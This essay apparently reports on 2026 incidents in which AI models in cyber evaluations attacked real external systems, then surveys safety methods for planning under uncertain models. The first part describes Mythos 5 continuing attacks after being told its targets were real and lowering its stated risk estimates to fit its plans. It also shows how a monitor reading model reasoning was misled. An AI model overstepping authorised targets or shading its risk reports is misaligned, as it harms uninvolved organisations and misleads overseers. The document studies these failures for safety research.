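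Accounts differ on whether the models escaped. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that they "broke out" of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Anthropic, they used a path that was already open and did not try to escape. "Broke out" suggests that the models defeated a barrier, but the barrier was missing.

### The evaluators' false picture

To measure what these models could do, Anthropic ran them without the classifiers and monitoring it uses in its public products, though they still had their ordinary safety training. Anthropic describes such tests as safe only if the environment is properly contained. The decision to leave out the safeguards therefore depended on the belief that the network was contained, which was false from January to late July.

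Anthropic already had evidence of the internet connection in its own records. It started reviewing transcripts on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic found signs of internet access and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. Monitoring the logs in real time or checking every network path before the tests could have revealed the open connection much earlier. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions either.

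The missing safeguards would probably have worked even though the models had a false picture of their situation. In later tests on the three July incidents, Anthropic's cyber classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments) of each transcript. The attack instructions triggered them, so it made no difference whether the target was real.

### How far false belief explains the attacks

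In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that the real systems were part of a simulation. If so, the models resembled the storeroom robot with the aged detector, which follows a sensible rule but has the wrong probabilities. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

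Its researchers tested the explanation by restarting the models from points in the original transcripts and changing the evidence. If a false belief causes the attack, correcting that belief should stop the attack.

Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software, the researchers added signs that the network was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet and not a replica reduced this route of attack to 0%. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of continuations.

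An agent with a 1% limit on the risk of harming outsiders would have stopped at the first serious sign of harm, but Mythos 5 behaved as if it could continue until someone proved the harm was real.

The system also seemed to adjust its stated probabilities to suit its plans. In one test, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. In such exchanges, it withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. A constraint on an agent's beliefs is useful only if those beliefs come from the evidence, because otherwise the agent can lower its estimate until its plan meets the constraint.

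The evidence was not especially hard to interpret. When the researchers showed each result from the run in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified signs of the real internet in about 1% of its actions.

Mythos 5 had some reason at first to believe it was in a simulation, because the prompt had ruled out internet access and designers make exercises look realistic. Anthropic also suggests that models may lean towards this conclusion because many of their training environments are simulations. But suppose one exercise in 1,000 is accidentally connected to the real internet, and a model makes ten independent observations that are each twice as likely if the connection is real. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a real connection rises from 0.1% to about 51%. Real observations are not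 fully independent, and some would count for less than a factor of two, but Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, which gave it many more than ten chances to observe such evidence.

### Recognizing the target without stopping

Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that the company was real, but this did not lead it to stop in any of them. Its main error was believing it had permission. In follow-up questions during the attack, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because the network could reach it and the name matched.

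The results of changing the evidence support this account. With the evidence unchanged, Opus 4.7 interacted with the company's system in about 69% of continuations. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate, which was 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and in nearly all of those continuations the model only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

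The model's false belief does not fully excuse the attack, even by its own estimates. When the researchers asked it to assign probabilities to possible explanations, it gave an average of 25% to the target being a real company unconnected to the exercise. A one-in-four chance of attacking an uninvolved company would exceed any reasonable risk limit. In repeated runs from key moments, the model considered ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

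### The model that stopped

The incident involving the internal research model best supports the false-belief explanation. After its assigned target went offline, the model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. The model then broke into an unrelated system, but stopped attacking when it recognized a real company's name.

In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign because only the most recent of the three models stopped, but it warned against drawing conclusions from isolated incidents. The September experiments justified that warning, since the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time when the researchers restarted it from the moment of recognition. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated,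 it might have continued indefinitely.

This model's beliefs clearly affected its behaviour. It stopped every time the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the systems were real, and never when they inserted one that the internet was simulated. But its reading of the evidence was biased. A separate copy judged 66% of the observations from the model's tests to be signs of the real internet, while the model itself had interpreted only 31% that way during the run.

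It also mattered that these models had no working way to decline, whereas the storeroom robot can respond to a high risk by taking a detour. When the researchers added a command that let the model end an impossible exercise without penalty, the model always gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working.

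### An attack after explicit correction

A separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) further weakens the false-belief explanation for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model had internet access by design in this test. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the model tried and failed to insert malicious code into a real software project. According to AISI, the model continued even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people unconnected to the test.

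This seems to conflict with the experiment in which one explicit statement stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its software, but the tasks and wording differed, so both results can be correct. Correct information about the target was sometimes, but not always, enough to stop the model. In Anthropic's replays from one point in the AISI transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models given the same history.

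These experiments are limited because Anthropic was investigating its own models and relied on language models to grade many of the answers. An edited transcript also still contains the model's earlier actions, which may encourage it to continue. When the researchers inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

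Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In all of those runs, it had correctly written that the systems or people were fake. These simulations cannot show what the model would do if it mistook real systems or people for fake ones.

Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organization, access to the transcripts and staff for METR's own investigation. That investigation is separate from METR's November 5, 2026 report on AI research at Anthropic, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

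### Whether the systems could use the contradicting evidence

In most of these failures, the system already had the contradicting evidence, so better sensors would not have fixed them. Uber's software measured the woman's movement and then deleted the measurements. Cruise's taxi tracked the pedestrian accurately but chose its manoeuvre based on a wrong classification of the impact. Mythos 5 had the evidence in its context and could recognize it when it appeared alone. Opus 4.7 drew the right conclusion about whether its target existed but seldom checked who had given permission.

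In Tempe, less than six seconds passed between detection and impact, so only the software or an operator already watching the road could have acted on the evidence. The Claude runs continued for hours, long enough for a person to intervene if anyone had been monitoring them.

In both cases, the developers had also disabled or left out one safeguard because they assumed another would work. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking, relying on the operator to step in. Anthropic had left out its classifiers, relying on the network being sealed. In Tempe, the operator's failure to step in had a different cause from the software's error, but in the Anthropic tests, the same open connection broke the containment and made the models' beliefs about their situation false.

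A monitor can also pick up a false picture from the system it watches. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning along with its actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims that everything was simulated led it to classify the actions as allowed. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Similarly, the storeroom robot's running belief cost gives no warning because it is computed from the same wrong model as the robot's decisions.

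Removing the reasoning would not always help. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model, but probably only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. The model's actions and their results did not trigger the monitor, perhaps because they gave little sign that anyone outside the exercise was affected.

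## What corrections guarantee and what they cost

An engineer who suspects that the storeroom detector misses more than 10% of spills could plan for the worst detector that seems plausible, or forbid the robot from entering any room that could have a spill. The engineer could also set the robot's threshold using rooms whose floors someone has inspected. Each method replaces the assumption that one model is correct with a different assumption, and most of them make the robot refuse to enter some clean rooms.

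### Planning for a set of models

Robust planning looks for a policy that meets the safety limit under every model in a chosen set. When the agent can see its state, planners often use an interval model, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each transition (*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, 2026). The planner assumes that an adversary picks the worst probabilities within these bounds.

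Suppose a robot's next step leads to a clear aisle with probability 0.7 to 0.9, a blocked aisle with probability 0.05 to 0.3 and a spill with probability 0.01 to 0.05. The lower bounds add up to 0.76. Robust value iteration computes the worst case by assigning the remaining 0.24 to the worst outcomes first, which raises the probability of a spill to 0.05 and of a blocked aisle to 0.25. It repeats this calculation for every state and action to find the policy with the best worst case.

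Hidden states make robust planning harder because each model in the set produces a different belief from the same readings. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) therefore uses finite-state controllers, which choose actions from a fixed number of memory states instead of a belief. The storeroom robot needs only two memory states, "no readings yet" and "one clear reading". It enters after a second clear reading and takes a detour after any alarm. The method finds the model on which the current controller does worst, improves the controller for that model, and repeats. Finite memory is a compromise because the best policy for a POMDP may need unlimited memory, and no algorithm can find that policy in general.

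Robust planners take the set of models as given, as Kraske and colleagues note. Tests are one way to get that set. If a technician tries the detector in 100 rooms with spills and it misses 10, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 4.9% to 17.6%. At 17.6%, the probability of a spill after two clear readings is 0.95%, just within the robot's 1% limit. If the technician tests only 20 rooms and the detector misses two, the interval's upper end rises to 31.7%. The robot then needs four clear readings, so it refuses 34% of clean rooms instead of 19%.

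When a set of models built from data contains the true model, the policy does at least as well in reality as in its worst case over the set. If the procedure produces such a set 95% of the time, the worst-case figure holds at least 95% of the time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes the simple proof of this guarantee as an exercise.

The guarantee does not apply if the true model lies outside the set. For example, if the detector ages after the 100 tests and starts missing 40% of spills, the robot still enters after two clear readings, and the real risk is 4.7%. The detector that repeats its first reading is also outside the set, even though its 10% miss rate is inside the interval, because every model in the set treats the readings as independent. Widening the interval would not bring this detector into the set.

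### Shields that use only what is possible

A designer who does not trust the probabilities may still know which events are possible. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, use this knowledge to build a shield, a safety filter that removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. The shield tracks the belief support, which is the set of states with a probability above zero:

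1. It starts with every state the agent could be in.
2. After an action, it finds every state that the action could lead to from any of these.
3. It drops the states that could not have produced the new observation.

In the row of four cells from Kaelbling and colleagues, after two attempts to move east, the agent's belief assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74 to the first, second and fourth cells. The belief support still contains all three because an attempt to move east sometimes takes the agent west.

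The shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, it will still have a way to avoid the bad states and reach its goal. Whether such a way exists depends only on the belief support, a result Carr and colleagues take from Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2021). A shield computed with the wrong transition probabilities is therefore still correct if the model includes the right set of possible transitions. If the only requirement is to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that never happen, but it must not omit any that can. The theorems also assume that the designer knows which observations each state can produce.

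In six simulated grid tasks, learning agents without a shield violated the constraint in an average of 3,153 out of 5,000 training episodes, while agents with a shield never did. Carr and colleagues also switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes. The agents averaged 1,867 violations during training if the shield was removed suddenly, but 27 if it was phased out gradually. They had largely learned to avoid what the shield forbade, but without it they were no longer guaranteed not to violate the constraint.

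Shields can also help an agent reach its goal. In one task, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but reached the goal after about 47 with one. But the shield treats a tiny risk like a large one. In a task where the agent has to evade another robot, the shield blocked moves that had a very low probability of collision and rarely harmed agents without a shield.

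In the storeroom, the shield would never let the robot enter, because the detector can miss a spill on any reading, so a spill stays in the belief support however many clear readings the robot gets. The designer could change this by assuming that the detector never misses a spill. The shield would then allow entry after one clear reading, and the robot would drive into 200 spills in 10,000 deliveries.

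In the row of cells, one omitted event can break the shield. Suppose the designer assumes that a step east never takes the agent west. After the first step, the belief support contains only the second and fourth cells, and after the next step only the fourth. The shield will now allow an action that is safe only in the fourth cell, although the agent has a 26% chance of being elsewhere. A later observation might rule out every state the model allows, which would prove the model wrong, but the agent may already have caused harm by then.

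*Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) applies the same idea to a robot that must never run out of battery. For each belief support and action, the shield stores the lowest charge at which the action is allowed. It blocks only actions that could exhaust the battery or leave the robot unable to reach its goal safely, so no other shield with the same guarantee could be less restrictive. The guarantee holds only if the robot always recognizes a charging station and its battery gauge has a known maximum error. If that maximum is two units, the robot treats a reading of 12 as 10, and the guarantee no longer holds if the gauge is occasionally wrong by four.

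### A threshold set from labelled cases

Conformal calibration requires a set of unsafe cases whose true state is known. These cases and a new unsafe case must be exchangeable, which means that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. The method does not require correct probabilities or a complete list of possible events. For example, a designer may want a filter that uses a model's predicted risk for each proposed action to miss at most a share $\alpha$ of unsafe actions.

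1. Record the predicted risk in $n$ labelled unsafe cases.
2. Let $k$ be $\alpha(n+1)$, rounded down, and set the threshold $T$ to the $k$-th lowest of these risks. The filter stops every action with a predicted risk of $T$ or more.
3. The filter misses a new unsafe case only if its predicted risk is below $T$. This would place it among the $k$ lowest of all $n+1$ unsafe cases.
4. Exchangeability makes every rank equally likely for the new case, so the probability of a miss is at most $k/(n+1)$, which is no more than $\alpha$.

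With 99 unsafe cases and a 5% miss rate, $k$ is 0.05 × 100 = 5. If the five lowest predicted risks among those cases are 0.4%, 0.9%, 1.5%, 2.2% and 3.0%, the filter stops any action with a predicted risk of at least 3.0%. The proof uses only the order of the predictions, so it holds even if actions with a predicted risk of 3.0% don't cause harm 3.0% of the time.

If $k$ is zero, the filter has to stop everything. A 5% miss rate therefore requires at least 19 labelled unsafe cases, and a 0.1% miss rate requires 999. Collecting that many may be impractical when each case is a crash.

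The 5% is the probability that the filter accepts an action if the action is unsafe. The share of accepted actions that are unsafe can be very different. Suppose the filter accepts 5% of unsafe actions and refuses 20% of safe ones. If 1% of proposed actions are unsafe, about 0.06% of accepted actions are unsafe. If half are unsafe, the figure is 5.9%.

The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 independent cases, nine calibration sets in ten produce a filter with a long-run miss rate between about 2% and 9%, and about 44% of all sets produce one with a rate above 5%. A designer who needs more assurance about a particular filter has to choose a lower threshold or collect more cases.

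A filter that misses 5% of spills overall may miss far more in some situations. If 4% of spills involve a solvent that gives off no vapour, a filter that misses all of these and 1% of the others misses about 5% overall. In a storeroom that holds only that solvent, it would miss every spill. Calibrating separately for each solvent would fix this, but would require at least 19 labelled spills of each.

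Using the filter can also change which cases it has to judge. Suppose a robot responds to each refusal by slightly changing its plan and asking again. If every new plan is unsafe and has an independent 5% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one of ten plans passes is about 40%. The calibration cases came from first attempts, so they are not exchangeable with the actions the robot finally takes. A planner that searches for actions with a low predicted risk causes the same problem without any visible refusals.

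A correction blocks more safe actions when the predicted risk does not separate them well from unsafe ones. The rice-pouring filter, for example, met its target but blocked 82% of harmless pours.

### A bound on the estimation error

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, use conformal calibration to set a limit on the error in a robot's estimate of its state, instead of calibrating a predicted risk. They record the true and estimated states in a set of test runs and take the largest error in each run. Their example uses 500 runs and requires the limit to hold in 95% of new runs, so they set it to the 476th smallest of these errors, 0.0742.

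The filter treats each obstacle as larger by this amount, plus a small allowance for error growth between measurements. It also uses a control barrier-value function, which gives the safety margin the robot can maintain for the rest of the run under the worst disturbances. The filter changes the proposed control as little as possible while limiting how fast this margin can shrink.

The resulting guarantee covers the robot's true state. If the assumptions hold and the robot starts in the region the filter certifies, it avoids every obstacle for the whole run with at least 95% probability. The guarantee allows errors within a run to depend on one another because each run counts as one case. Like other conformal guarantees, it holds on average over runs, so the failure rate on a particular route could exceed 5%.

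Jahanshahi and Chen assume that the designer knows the robot's dynamics, the sensor's output function, limits on noise and disturbances, a model of the estimator and a limit on how fast the estimation error can grow. The growth limit in their example seems to be too low. They set it to 0.0146 per second, but the allowed disturbance alone can change the velocity error by 0.1 per second along each axis. A valid limit would add only about 0.01 to the error radius, because the measurements are 0.02 seconds apart, but the proof requires one.

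A larger radius changes how the robot moves, which may change its estimation errors, so they also repeat the calibration with the new filter until the radius settles. Their simulation does not really test this step, because the control inputs cancel out of the error equation, so the filter cannot affect the errors.

The paper shows one run, in which the robot passes safely between obstacles, and reports that safety exceeded 95%, without giving the number of runs or how often the filter intervened. It attributes the safety above 95% to conservative worst-case assumptions. A larger error radius shrinks the certified region, and outside that region the filter may find no acceptable control. Relaxing the constraint would let the robot continue, but without the guarantee.

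### Conformal calibration without true states

The belief-space filter of Vahs and colleagues also uses conformal prediction, but applies it to particles from the robot's own belief. After each measurement, the filter tracks how close each particle has come to the forbidden region, then chooses a control that keeps a required number of particles safe until the next measurement. With 8,000 particles and a required safety of 99%, it must protect 7,921 and may ignore the other 79.

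This filter needs no record of true states, because Vahs and colleagues assume that the particles are independent samples from the true belief. They acknowledge that this holds only approximately for a finite number of particles. The assumption also requires a correct sensor model. After two clear readings from the aged storeroom detector, about 25 of 8,000 particles would represent a spill. The filter could ignore all of them and let the robot enter, although the real risk is 4.7%.

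Vahs and colleagues get a guarantee for a whole run by multiplying the guarantees for the intervals between measurements. If each interval is safe with probability $1-\delta$, the lower bound on the probability that the whole run is safe is $(1-\delta)^M$ for $M$ measurements. One of their simulations lasts up to ten seconds, with five measurements per second. It requires only a 90% probability of safety per interval, because the robot would not move from its initial belief under a stricter requirement. Over 50 measurements, the bound is about 0.5%. The robot stayed safe in up to 97% of runs, so the bound is almost useless for predicting its performance.

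Even this bound holds only if each interval meets the required safety level given that the robot has been safe so far, but the particles represent a belief based only on measurements. If the intervals don't meet this condition, their failure probabilities may add up. With 99% safety per interval, this would reduce the guarantee over 50 measurements from 61% to 50%.

The formula that Vahs and colleagues print for choosing $\delta$ also appears to contain a mistake. For a whole-run failure probability of at most $\delta_a$, it should be

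$$\delta = 1-(1-\delta_a)^{1/M}$$

but the paper has $\delta_a$ in place of $1-\delta_a$. With a 5% failure limit and 50 measurements, the correct formula allows a risk of about 0.1% per interval. The printed formula allows 5.8%, which guarantees a safe run with a probability of only 5% instead of 95%.

The simulations show unusually clearly what an agent gives up for safety. In one task, a robot locates itself by measuring its distance from an antenna. Each row of the table gives the results of 100 runs.

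| Controller | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the goal | 53% | 37% | 33% |
| Heads for the goal, with the filter | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| Gathers information first | 97% | 41% | 40% |
| Gathers information first, with the filter | 95% | 98% | 95% |

The filter alone made the robot safe but almost useless, because its belief was too spread out for it to approach the goal. A controller that first moved the robot to an area with better measurements restored most of its usefulness without relaxing the safety limit. In these tests, the robot could always improve its position estimate by moving. The storeroom robot can't improve its belief this way if the detector is its only source of information and repeats its first reading.

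### An adaptive threshold that never sees a violation

ConstrainedZero, the planner of Moss and colleagues, adjusts its risk threshold as it plans. It searches a tree of possible future beliefs and estimates the failure probability $F(b,a)$ of each action, with help from a neural network. If $\Delta_0$ is the target failure probability, the threshold $\Delta(b)$ changes after each estimate as follows:

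$$\Delta(b) \leftarrow \Delta(b) + \eta\,(\text{err} - \Delta_0)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and err is 1 if $F(b,a)$ exceeds the current threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold therefore depends on the model's failure estimates, not on actual violations. If the storeroom robot used this method with an aged detector, hitting a spill would not change its threshold.

The update is based on adaptive conformal inference, a method Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021. It compares predictions with actual outcomes and adjusts until the long-run error rate reaches a target. Moss and colleagues say the threshold converges to the target safety level, but their version of err measures how often an estimate exceeds the threshold. With a target of 1%, the threshold is stable when 1% of the estimates are above it, whatever the real failure rate.

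The update is also unusual for a safety rule because it raises the threshold when the estimated risk is high. The planner selects actions using the larger of $\Delta_0$ and $\Delta(b)$, so the limit can become looser than the target but never stricter. It also keeps the threshold at or above the lowest estimated risk, so at least one action is always available. If the lowest estimated risk is 30%, the planner will accept an action with that risk, which may be the best choice available but exceeds a 1% target.

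Replacing err with an indicator of real violations would make matters worse, because each violation would then raise the threshold. A rule that responds to harm has to lower the threshold after a violation, which is possible only if the robot finds out that the violation happened.

Moss and colleagues train the network on simulated episodes labelled by whether the true simulated state led to a failure, so training does use actual outcomes within the simulator. These labels can correct the network's errors in predicting those outcomes, but they can't correct for ways the simulator differs from the real world.

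In simulation the method worked well. In a task where an agent has to work out its position before stopping, the target failure rate was 1%, and the agent failed in 1% of 100 runs, compared with 66% with a fixed threshold. In a carbon storage task with a 5% target, it failed in 5% of runs with the method and 69% with a fixed threshold. The method's looser limit probably led to fewer failures because, when every action exceeds a fixed limit, the search rule scores them all zero and can no longer identify the least dangerous one.

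One failure in 100 runs could also occur with a true failure rate of about 5%, so the first result does not show that the agent met its 1% target. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the threshold with approximate estimates may cause deviations from the target.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Main assumption | Guarantee about the true state | True-state labels | Cost in refused safe actions |
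|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust planning | The set contains the true model | Meets the limit for every model in the set | Optional, to build the set | Grows with the set; 19% to 34% of clean rooms in the storeroom example |
| Possibility-based shield | The model omits no possible event | No violations | None | Every action that could lead to harm, including all entries in the storeroom |
| Conformal threshold | New unsafe cases are exchangeable with labelled ones | Limits the average share of unsafe actions accepted | Labelled unsafe cases | Depends on the predictor; 40% and 82% of harmless pours in the rice test |
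| Conformal error bound with barrier filter | Exchangeable runs, known dynamics and valid error limits | Limits the average share of runs with a violation | True states throughout the calibration runs | Not reported |
| Belief-space filter | Particles are samples from the true belief | Limits risk between measurements; weaker over a whole run | None | Not counted; goal reached in 5% of runs instead of 53% without information gathering |
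| ConstrainedZero | Accurate simulator and failure estimates | None proved | Simulated outcomes, for training | Not reported |

Of the entries in the table, only true-state labels from real runs could reveal that a detector has become worse than its model. These labels also become outdated, since a threshold calibrated before the detector aged has the same weakness as an interval estimated then. An operator could keep the labels current by inspecting one in 20 of the rooms the robot enters. Under the two-reading rule, these inspections would find about one spill per 10,000 deliveries with the original detector and about 16 with the aged one.
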